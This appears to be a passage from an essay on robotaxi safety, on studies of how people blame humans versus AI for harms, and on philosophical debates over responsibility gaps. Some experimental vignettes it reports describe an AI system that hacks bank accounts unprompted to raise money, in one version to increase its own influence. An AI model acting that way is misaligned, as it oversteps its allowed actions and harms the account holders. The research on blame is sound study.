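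A software update can also correct the whole fleet, as it did with the A320s, but only if the correction works. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after they had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, and the November incidents happened after the company had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The same article lists a recall over stopped school buses and a pause in service because cars were entering flooded streets. These failures don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on average, but they give regulators a reason to look at more than the average, and to limit how many cars can run new software until it has been shown to work.

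### Safer than whom?

"Safer than a human driver" usually means safer than the average of everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, people who are texting and people in old cars with poor brakes. A sober, careful person in a new car could be safer than that average, and might or might not be safer than a Waymo. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In a study that Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, using insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference, but it is not known how much of it is due to drunk or distracted driving.

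A robotaxi's safety should be compared with that of whatever it replaces. If it takes home someone who would have driven drunk, comparing it with the average driver understates the benefit. If it replaces a professional taxi driver, it should be compared with taxi drivers, but Waymo points out that nobody publishes the necessary data on them. If it replaces a bus or a train, the passenger may have switched to a more dangerous way of travelling.

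Waymo argues that its service would increase crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This understates its case. With a crash rate 82% lower, its cars would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced to cause as many injury crashes. But the calculation works only for trips that people would otherwise have made by car. A trip that replaces a bus journey removes almost no human driving, so nearly all of its risk is new.

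Some critics would rather put the effort into lower speed limits and better public transport, which can reduce deaths without new software. Governments can do these things and also permit robotaxis, so the critics are objecting more to relying on driverless cars than to allowing them.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

People seem to want a much larger safety margin than positive risk balance requires. In a survey published in 2019, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept traffic risks of different sizes, described as coming from either human-driven or self-driving cars. They compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. About half the respondents wanted the risk to be a hundred times lower than it is now.

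A car that is five times as safe has 80% fewer crashes. Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes would meet that lower standard, and its figure for serious injuries, about nineteen times as safe, would meet it easily. Neither would meet the standard of a hundred times as safe. The public probably cares most about deaths, and the figure for those is still unknown.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the psychological reasons in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. They found that people distrust algorithms and also think they drive better than average. Someone who believes he is safer than most drivers will see a car that is only slightly safer than average as less safe than he is. In a 2019 survey of American drivers by Michael Nees, most respondents also rated themselves as safer than average, and they wanted self-driving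 cars to be safer still before being allowed on public roads.

Overconfidence is a poor basis for a safety standard, because most drivers cannot be much safer than most other drivers. It is also relevant only to passengers. Pedestrians' own driving skill does not protect them from the driver who hits them, so they should want that driver replaced by anything safer. All of these studies were also about imagined cars, and people may demand less safety once they have ridden in real ones. Schneier expects attitudes to change with experience.

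A third possible reason is betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of being harmed by something that was supposed to protect us. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff demonstrated it in five studies published in 2003. In one, participants chose between two airbags. With the first, a person in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the force of the airbag itself. Most chose the first. In 10,000 serious crashes, that choice would mean 99 more deaths (200 instead of 101) to avoid one caused by the airbag. When Koehler and Gershoff replaced the airbag deaths with an equal risk from another source, most people chose the safer option. In a 2011 follow-up, they linked the effect to emotional reactions and were able to weaken it.

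As a rule for policy this would cause many avoidable deaths, but it shows that some people care enough about the pathway to accept almost twice the risk of death. It may not carry over fully to driverless cars, because pedestrians have not chosen to trust the car as its passengers have. Koehler and Gershoff also told their participants exactly how large each risk was, so participants could learn nothing new about the airbag's safety from a death it caused. Outside an experiment, people often do learn something new about safety from an unfamiliar kind of failure. In San Francisco, the first collision was evidence about one human driver, but the robotaxi's dragging of the woman exposed a fault in the whole fleet, and Cruise had to recall 950 cars to correct it.

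## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine both played a part?

People who want driverless cars to be several times safer than human drivers are judging a risk in advance. After a death, people judge whoever was involved, and those judgements may influence how they vote or decide a case as jurors. Psychologists study such judgements with vignettes, which are short invented stories. They give different groups of people versions that differ in one detail, then ask who caused the harm and who deserves the blame.

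In some experiments people blame the human more than the machine, and in others they blame the machine more. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the human and the machine did in the stories.

### The hacked bank accounts

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with British and American participants recruited online. Their stories are about theft, not death. In the basic version, a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own that the best way is to hack into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how far each could have foreseen what happened. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

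The 50 participants in the first experiment rated the AI 80.4 on average for causing the losses, and the user 42.2. Their average blame ratings were 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. The second experiment varied how much the user had decided.

| What the user chose | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Only the goal | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
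| Neither | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the first row, the user tells the AI to break into the accounts. In the last row, he only mentions his political ambitions, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence in society. Participants judged this last story almost exactly as they judged the one in which the AI chose only the means. Their judgements depended on who had chosen the crime. But each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

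When the user ordered the break-in, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI. They therefore treated both as but-for causes, but blamed the user nearly twice as much as the AI.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

| Part played | Cause rating for a human | Cause rating for an AI |
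|---|---|---|
| Orders the break-in | 82 | 56 |
| Carries out the order | 84 | 62 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Chooses to hack in response | 93 | 80 |

The human scored higher than the AI in every part. The gap in blame was even wider in the last row, where a human who chose to hack scored 94 and an AI that made the same choice scored 74.

In the swapped stories, as in an influence death, a system's words lead to a person's act. Participants rated the AI about twice as high when it had recommended the specific crime as when it had only suggested making money, so they did not treat the human's decision as cancelling the AI's contribution. But Henry is an adult who robs other people, and people might not judge a chatbot the same way after the death of a distressed teenager.

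### Adding the developer

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. The user's average rating as a cause was about 38, compared with 51 in the story without a developer, and his blame rating was about 36, compared with 50. The AI's ratings changed little. In the new story, the user also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, against the developer's instructions. That should have made him look worse, so adding the developer may have lowered his ratings by more than these differences.

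In another version, the user ordered the break-in. The developer had already found that the system could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants still rated the developer 78 as a cause, even though someone else had committed the crime. They rated the criminal user 86, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment casts doubt on their inference that a new human in the story affects only how people judge the other humans. They added no human, but split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated him 25 as a cause, half his rating when the AI was a single system. A simpler explanation is that a user who made a harmless request seems less important whenever there are more culprits besides him. These comparisons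 are also between people recruited for separate experiments, so differences between the groups could explain some of the change.

Splitting the AI added no new wrongdoing, only a more detailed description. Summers and Coronado's method of counting steps has the same weakness.

### Two drivers and a pedestrian

The driving experiments are closer to real reliance deaths. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) used stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. In most of them, the car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and is supposed to step in after an error. Either driver can be a human or a machine.

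In one story, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had swerved, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. In the other story, as in the Tempe crash, the main driver heads towards the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve away.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 American participants. These ratings combine blame and causal responsibility.

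| Main driver and second driver, both at fault | Main driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |

The human's rating is about the same whether the other driver is a human or a machine. The machine's rating is 10 to 15 points lower when it shares the car with a human than with another machine. So participants seem to have excused the machine because a human was there, rather than blaming the human more.

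How large is the effect? Over five studies, humans received the following number of points more than machines when both had erred.

| Study | Participants in these comparisons | Extra blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 786 | 16.9 |
| Second study | 382 | 17.5 |
| Drivers must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Stories laid out as newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| The same articles, shown to a national sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

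The last study is the best guide to what Americans think, because its sample was nationally representative. Its gap of 2.6 points is small, though unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of that size. The two newspaper studies used the same materials, so the much larger gap in the first probably reflects who took part. Most demographic groups in the national sample did blame the human more, as Awad and Levine emphasise, but the average difference would be hard to notice in any one person's answers.

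### When the machine drives alone

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed a driver who made a mistake and crashed more when the driver was a machine than when it was a human. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, each person read several stories with a single driver, which was always a human for some participants and always a machine for the others.

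*Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) also found that people blame automated systems more than humans for road accidents, according to Carro and Lagnado's summary. In an initial study reported in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people put more blame on the autonomous vehicle in five of six crash scenarios.

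Franklin and colleagues asked a different question from Awad and Levine. They compared a machine's mistake with a human's identical mistake when nobody else in the car could be blamed. Awad and Levine's participants compared two drivers who had both failed to save the same pedestrian. A person can think a machine's error is worse than a human's when each is alone, and still blame a human supervisor more when both are at fault.

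That doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Awad and Levine's second study also included cars with only one driver. When the lone driver failed to swerve, Awad and colleagues report an average of 76 for both humans and machines. The type of mistake may explain the lack of a gap. In their second study, Franklin and colleagues found clearly higher blame for machines in complex and unfamiliar situations, but the result for simple ones was inconclusive. Failing to avoid a pedestrian when the next lane is clear is a fairly simple mistake. In that study, the difficulty of the situation also mattered more than who was driving. Average blame was about 73 per story for simple situations and 47 for complex ones.

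Awad and colleagues' participants gave the human in a fully automated car about 33 points for the pedestrian's death, although the car did all the driving. Some people apparently think a passenger accepts some responsibility by getting in.

### Machines that seem to follow orders

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. They used stories about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was human, the other was either an AI or another human, and the story did not reveal who made the mistake. Participants held the first member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI. This happened even when they imagined being the first member themselves,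 although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as constrained by its instructions and assigned role, and so see the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. Their statistical tests supported this explanation over two others, that an AI colleague threatens people's sense of worth and that people think AI lacks a mind. But such tests show that judgements of autonomy and responsibility are correlated, not that one causes the other. The researchers also did not register their hypotheses in advance.

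*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the human's choices are restricted. In a simulation, 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

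People with only one available action felt much less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to it and known less about what was going on. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two made no significant difference. People in the single-action group could refuse the AI's choice but rarely did, and being able to refuse evidently didn't make them feel in charge.

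Although these overseers felt less responsible, they did not hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did. The experiment measured only the overseers' own views. An outsider might still blame them, which is the danger that the term "moral crumple zone" describes.

### Why people judge this way

The simplest explanation is that people blame whoever acted closest to the harm. This fits the story in which the AI chooses to hack, and the one in which the tool that carried out the hack scored higher than the language model that planned it. It doesn't fit the story in which the user orders the break-in, where the AI was closer to the theft but scored lower than the user. It also does little to explain the driving results. When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, having the last chance to act changed a driver's rating by less than two points in four of Awad and Levine's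 five studies.

People also look for whoever broke a rule, which is close to Hart and Honoré's principle of abnormality. This explains why they blame a driver who swerves into a pedestrian and an AI that commits a crime in response to a harmless request. It may also be why people blamed the user less when the developer had skipped safety tests. But it can't explain why people blame one party more than the other when both have done wrong, and in most reliance deaths the machine and the human have both failed. Nor can it explain why Franklin's participants judged the same mistake differently when a machine made it.

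The role of foreseeability is harder to assess because judging that someone could foresee a harm may be a result of blaming them as well as a reason for it. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the losses at 52 when the user ordered the break-in and 69 when the AI chose it, though the AI robbed the same bank both times. People may have decided that the AI was more to blame and then judged it more able to foresee the losses. Foreseeability also doesn't fully explain blame, since participants thought the developer who ignored the test results could foresee the harm better than the criminal user could, yet they blamed the user more, presumably because he wanted the theft.

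Perceived autonomy, meaning how freely someone seems to have acted, explains more of the results than any of these. An AI that follows an order seems to have had little choice, whereas a human who follows the same order could have refused. This fits the results from the role-swap experiment, the bank teams and the drone overseers. Perceived autonomy may also explain why people blame a car less when a human is present, if they see the human as the one in charge.

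Autonomy does not explain two results. First, the AI that chose its own goal did not get more blame than the AI that chose only the means, even though it had more autonomy. Perhaps there is a threshold, and once a system picks the harmful means, people treat its choice somewhat like an intervening act. Second, Franklin and colleagues found that a machine driving alone gets more blame than a human, even though people think the machine is less free.

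They considered whether people judge machines' failures more harshly because they expect machines to drive better. Their participants expected machines to make slightly more mistakes. People might instead hold machines to a higher standard regardless of expectations, which would fit the large safety margins they demand of driverless cars, but the experiment could not confirm this. Awad and Levine raise another possibility, that people who blame a car are really blaming the company behind it. A company can choose freely, so the machine's lack of freedom would be no reason to excuse the company.

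The psychologist Mark Alicke combined several of these ideas in 2000 in what he called the culpable control model. On his account, people consider three kinds of control:

- control over one's own behaviour, which is strong when someone acts freely and on purpose
- causal control, which depends on how much the act contributed to the harm and how close it was to it
- control over the outcome, which is strong when someone wanted and foresaw the harm

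The user who orders the break-in has the first and third kinds of control, while the AI that carries it out has mainly the second. Carro and Lagnado think this explains why people blame the user more. Their model can accommodate most of the findings, but this is partly because it does not specify how much weight each kind of control should have. It has difficulty explaining why participants rated the developer's causal role almost as highly as the user's, since the developer neither wanted the theft nor was close to it. Carro and Lagnado have to bring in the developer's broken duties to explain that rating. They also did not measure perceived control directly.

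Alicke also thought that people who already feel hostile towards someone tend to exaggerate how much control that person had. If he is right, asking people how much control someone had will not reveal why they blame that person, because some of their answers will result from the blame.

### From ratings to verdicts

These experiments are a limited guide to deaths caused by AI. Most participants were British or American and took part online. The bank stories, unlike Awad and Levine's, don't involve a death, and a grieving family might change people's judgements in ways that a financial loss does not. Awad and Levine collected the data for their first two studies in 2017, before the Tempe crash and before most people had any experience of automated cars. Participants who give a machine 57 points for blame may also mean different things. They may mean that somebody deserves punishment, or only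 that the machine caused the harm, as when people blame a forest fire for driving them from their homes.

The ratings also do not show who deserves blame. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports that people blame supervising drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. People who don't know about automation complacency may notice only that the driver failed to brake.

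Any prediction about juries is an inference, because none of these researchers studied them. Awad and Levine expected juries to be biased towards clearing the manufacturer when the car and the driver had both made errors, and they suggested that national safety rules might have to make up for this bias. Their largest study gives only weak support for that expectation. If jurors divided the fault between a supervising human and a machine in proportion to the ratings, the human would get about 56% and the machine 44% based on the first study, or about 51% and 49% based on the national sample.

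The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned the driver 67% of the fault, but he had behaved worse than the human in the vignette, who only fails to swerve. The jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, which shows that jurors can put most of the fault on a driver and still treat the manufacturer severely.

The experiments suggest that the way lawyers describe the machine could matter more than any general bias. If the trial evidence is mostly about what "the software" did, jurors may excuse it as something that only followed instructions. If they hear about managers who saw a warning and released the product anyway, they may judge the company as Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the developer. A defendant has a reason to implicate as many other parties as possible. In courts where shares of fault must add up to 100%, each new party can also reduce the others' shares.

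When a driverless car kills someone, no supervising human can share the blame with the machine, so the company will probably bear most of it. A defence lawyer might still try to blame a passenger. Participants gave the human in a fully automated car 33 points of blame, which suggests that a few jurors would consider that argument.

Jurors also hear days of evidence, receive instructions from a judge and have to reach a verdict together. Franklin and colleagues argue that even a small average difference in blame can grow as people adopt the majority view around them. That could happen in a jury too, although discussion might instead lead jurors to notice that they had excused the machine too easily.

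## Is a death morally worse when the machine acted on its own?

When people blame a lone machine more than a lone human for the same mistake, they may have noticed something morally relevant, or they may only be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of accident. Philosophers have argued about this for more than twenty years, often using military robots as their example. The question is difficult partly because a "worse" death can mean a greater loss to the person who dies, more wrongful conduct by whoever caused it, or more blame for somebody, and the causal pathway doesn't affect all three equally.

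### The same life lost

Suppose three women of the same age and health die on the same road in one week. A man runs down the first because he hates her. A driver reading a message hits the second. A driverless car hits the third because its software mistakes her for a shadow. Many philosophers think death is bad for the person who dies because it deprives her of the life she would otherwise have had. On that account, all three women lose the same thing, so their deaths are equally bad for them.

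The conduct behind the deaths differs greatly. The first driver committed murder and the second was careless. To judge the third death, we would need to know what the company did, because a firm that rushed out untested software acted worse than one that tested it for years. Doing the wrong thing is also different from being to blame for it. A nurse who gives a fatal dose because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has done the wrong thing, but she isn't to blame. A company can also deserve blame for releasing dangerous software even if, by luck, it never kills anyone.

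On this view, the pathway affects how wrong the conduct was and who deserves blame, but not how bad the death was. A regulator measuring the harm done by a fleet of cars can therefore count the deaths without considering how each one came about.

Some people feel that a person killed by a machine suffers an extra indignity. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human soldiers, so an army that sends a machine goes beyond what those soldiers agreed to. Whatever its merits in war, this argument doesn't apply to road deaths, because a pedestrian hasn't given anybody permission to kill her. An indignity would also be a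 wrong done to the victim rather than a larger loss.

The pathway can still change how much other people suffer. A family may find a death harder to bear if nobody can explain it, and people may become afraid to cross the road. Someone who counts harms should include these too, but they don't make the loss of the life itself any greater.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that machines create a new moral problem is about blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

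1. We can hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody can. The operator answers for a machine that works as the manual describes, but not for one whose brakes suddenly fail.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what it then does.

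He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they do.

Matthias's third premise fits today's robotaxis poorly, because the companies train the software, test it and decide when to release a new version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* states his idea more broadly, as growing complexity and shrinking direct control. That version fits a robotaxi, but it also fits an airliner or a large hospital, where we don't usually conclude that nobody is responsible.

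The first premise is harder to assess because it's unclear what people must be able to predict. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. At that rate, they would have about 62 more in the next 92 million miles, which is about half a year's driving. The company can predict roughly how many crashes there will be, though not where each will happen or what will cause it, and it can decide whether to send the cars out.

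The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. His original argument was about a different problem, that nobody is responsible, which enforcement could not fix. If large companies escape the consequences of what their machines do, somebody is responsible but too powerful to be held to account, and better enforcement could help.

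Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an AI system, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human had done this, it would be a war crime. He then considered everyone who might be responsible:

- The designers may have warned the army that the system could choose the wrong targets. The more independently it chooses, the less its choices are theirs, much as parents stop being responsible for what their grown children do.
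- The commanding officer ordered its use but did not choose the target.
- The machine chose the target, but nobody can punish it, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow added a premise from the ethics of war, that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can properly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. It follows that nobody should use this weapon. If we simply decided to hold the officer responsible, officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control", in the words of a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*.

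### Who took the risk?

In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich rejected the claim that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argued that an officer who can send the weapon or keep it on the ground has some control over the outcome, even without controlling each step towards it, and that being in command can itself make a person responsible.

Sven Nyholm had reached a similar conclusion in 2018. He accepted that a car or a military robot can have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but argued that it does not act on its own, because humans start, supervise and manage the activity. He called this a collaboration in which the humans are in charge. With a supervised car, the driver is partly in charge, while with a robotaxi it is the company that monitors the fleet and updates its software.

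Daniel Tigard (2021) denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. He described holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. We already respond to wrongdoing in many ways, such as demanding an explanation, withdrawing trust or insisting on a change of behaviour. Some of these responses could be directed at a machine even though it can't suffer punishment.

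Other philosophers spread responsibility more widely. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, assigns it through the military chain of command, where superiors already answer for what they allow their subordinates to do. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, also approaches the question through collective responsibility. A robotaxi company has a comparable hierarchy. But when responsibility is spread out, it can happen in practice that no one is held responsible, since each manager can blame the one above or below.

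These replies work well when somebody took an unreasonable risk. We blame a drunk driver even though he can't predict whom he will hit or where. The replies are less convincing when everyone behaved well. Suppose a company tests its cars thoroughly, publishes the results and reduces deaths by four fifths, and then a car kills a man because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) concentrates on harms that nobody foresaw, because responsibility for them is the hardest to assign.

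Perhaps nobody is to blame in such a case, but this also happens without AI. If a careful driver's tyre bursts because of an undetectable flaw and the car kills a cyclist, we call it a tragic accident. To show that driverless cars create a special gap in responsibility, Matthias and Sparrow need a death in which a wrong was done but no person did it. Their argument therefore depends on whether a machine can do wrong.

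### Four gaps instead of one

In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that philosophers had been using the term "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The examples below apply their categories to driving.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom we can fairly blame | A well-tested robotaxi kills someone through a fault that nobody could have foreseen |
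| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own part in what happened | An engineer can't explain why the software she trained took a woman for a shadow |
| Public accountability | An explanation that officials owe to citizens | A licensing agency approves a fleet using a safety model that it can't inspect |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties in advance and are able and motivated to carry them out | Uber tests cars on public roads without a safety department |

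Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. A company could close the second gap by keeping better records, even if nobody deserved blame. The third gap may have more to do with commercial secrecy than with machine learning. The fourth gap arises before anyone dies, and it is at least as serious when a car has a human supervisor. Uber's operator in Tempe had a clear duty to watch the road, but the company had done little to ensure she did.

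The philosopher Linda Eggert points out that moral responsibility is a condition for punishment but not for compensation. Someone may owe a victim's family money because they benefited from the activity that killed the victim, or agreed in advance to cover the losses. So even where there is a responsibility gap, a society could compensate every family without first finding a culprit.

Eggert still sees some value in having a wrongdoer who can put things right. She asks whether we should prefer a world with more harm, in which victims can hold someone accountable, to a world with less harm and no accountability. She thinks it would be "fetishistic" to choose the extra harm just so that somebody can be held accountable. She leaves open how much weight accountability should have when the difference in harm is small.

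Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will be haunted by her choice whatever she does. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to carry that burden. This may be a benefit in an intensive care unit, but it matters little for most road deaths. A company whose software failed to recognise a pedestrian did not face a tragic choice, and relieving it of responsibility would only weaken its reasons to improve the software.

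Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, ask whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and reject the idea that responsibility is the crucial question. Their question also makes sense for cars. It lets us condemn a fleet that protects its passengers by endangering cyclists, even if we can't find a culprit.

### Killing without reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would survive any improvement in the technology. In 2015 they offered two. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), by Danaher, sets out the first:

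1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if programmers can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. Nobody can do this, because any set of rules will sometimes give an answer that strikes us as wrong.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has distinguished supporters, including the philosopher John McDowell, but the first has become less plausible. As Danaher pointed out at the time, programmers can train a machine on examples instead of explicit rules. Today's language models can discuss a moral dilemma without containing a list of moral principles. They may still lack moral judgement, but we can no longer infer that from the lack of a list.

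Their second objection doesn't depend on how programmers build the machine:

1. It is wrong, or at least there is a strong reason against it, to leave decisions about life and death to something that can't act for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for the right reasons, because it has no beliefs or attitudes about what counts as a reason.
3. So there is a strong reason not to leave such decisions to a machine, even one that never picks the wrong target.

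They supported the first premise with an imaginary racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, yet something is badly wrong with what he does. They also imagined a soldier who feels nothing about killing and can't respond to moral reasons. They argued that if we would hesitate to send an army of such soldiers, we should hesitate to send machines.

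A machine is more like the second soldier than the first, because it doesn't hate anybody. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to Purves and his colleagues, also rejects their conclusion.

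Acting on the objection raised by Purves and his colleagues could lead to more mistakes. Suppose, using Danaher's figures, that a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the human picks 200 wrong targets and the machine 50, so someone who insists on using the human has to justify 150 additional mistakes. Purves and his colleagues do not go that far. They describe their objection as a strong reason that other considerations can outweigh, including a machine's much better record.

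They also accept the odd consequence that their argument gives us a moral objection to a "smart" landmine that spares civilians, and that this objection doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine. The smart mine would choose whom to kill without acting for the right reasons, while the ordinary one doesn't choose because it kills whoever steps on it. They answer that the smart mine may still be better overall because it kills fewer civilians. That is surely correct, but it suggests that the objection is fairly weak when lives are at stake.

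Philosophers who think that machines aren't agents reject this whole line of argument. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow and Purves's group both rely on an incoherent idea of a machine that makes real decisions but can't be responsible for them. If the decisions belong to the people who programmed and deployed the machine, we should examine those people's reasons, and the machine adds no new wrong. Sparrow's later paper *Robots and respect* looks for a deeper source of the intuition that killer robots are wrong, and the strongest version of his case depends on seeing the robot, rather than the person who sent it, as the killer.

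### Handing over the decision

Eggert's account covers both weapons and driverless cars. She uses the term "autonomised harming" for cases where an algorithm, rather than a person, decides whether to harm someone and whom. She starts by asking whether a pedestrian killed by a driverless car has had their rights violated or was merely unlucky. This is a puzzle because we normally think that violating someone's right means breaking a duty owed to that person, and a driverless car has no duties.

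Eggert considers three answers. The first is to treat the death as bad luck, like a lightning strike. She finds this inadequate because people had a right not to be hit and the death should have consequences such as compensation. The second is to accept, as Judith Thomson did, that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. But then a falling boulder could violate your rights, which few people believe. The third is to program the machine to behave as if it had duties. She thinks this only imitates moral agency, since a moral agent has to recognise moral reasons as moral reasons.

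She thinks that machines lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to notice what matters morally, to reason about it and to care about getting it right. She argues that we owe it to one another to leave moral decisions to agents who have this ability. That is why we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a judge, even one who usually reached the correct verdict. Like Purves and his colleagues, she offers this as one reason among others, not as a ban.

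The argument is more plausible for some deaths than for others. Purves and his colleagues distinguish three ways a machine can go wrong: it can get the facts wrong, make the wrong moral judgement, or carry out a sound decision badly. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along the road in San Francisco got the facts wrong, because it had misclassified the collision. Software that was better at recognising people might have helped, but moral receptiveness wouldn't have, because the software had failed to recognise that a person was under the car.

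Most known failures of driverless cars are of this kind, so neither Eggert nor Purves and his colleagues give us much reason to think they are worse than a human driver's mistakes. Their arguments are stronger when a car has to choose between two victims, or when a system calculates that harming someone will help achieve its goal. In the second case, the system has in some sense represented the harm and acted anyway. Even then, this makes the death more wrongful only if the system's selection counts as a decision that moral standards apply to.

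### Operators who take the blame

In a reliance death, we risk blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and she argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Air France 447 is one of her main examples.

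One can accept her claim and still deny that there is any responsibility gap. Matthias feared that we would find nobody responsible, whereas Elish feared that we would too easily hold the operator responsible, as the last person who could have acted. Tuovinen mentions a suspicion that Tesla programmed its cars to switch Autopilot off when a crash was imminent, so that the company could shift the blame. A company that did this would be deliberately building a moral crumple zone.

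But an operator can be badly placed to prevent a death and still be at fault. Suppose three people are each supervising a car when it fails to brake for a pedestrian. Ann has been watching the road for an hour, and her attention drifts for a few seconds. Ben glances at a message because the car has driven him to work for two years without a mistake. Carl is watching a film. A psychologist could have predicted that some supervisors would do each of these things.

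Predictability alone excuses none of them. A shopkeeper can predict that a few customers will steal, and the thieves are still to blame. Ann is excused because she was trying, and people can't sustain attention indefinitely by trying harder. She had little control over the lapse, while Carl had complete control over whether to start the film. Ben is in between because he chose to look away, but the car's long record of success gave him misleading evidence that it was safe, and he may never have heard of automation complacency.

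We might try to blame Ann for her earlier choice to switch the system on, as we blame a drunk driver for drinking rather than for his slow reactions. That choice makes her culpable only if she knew, or should have known, that she would probably stop paying attention. The manufacturer told her she could use the system as long as she watched the road, so it is hard to see what she did wrong.

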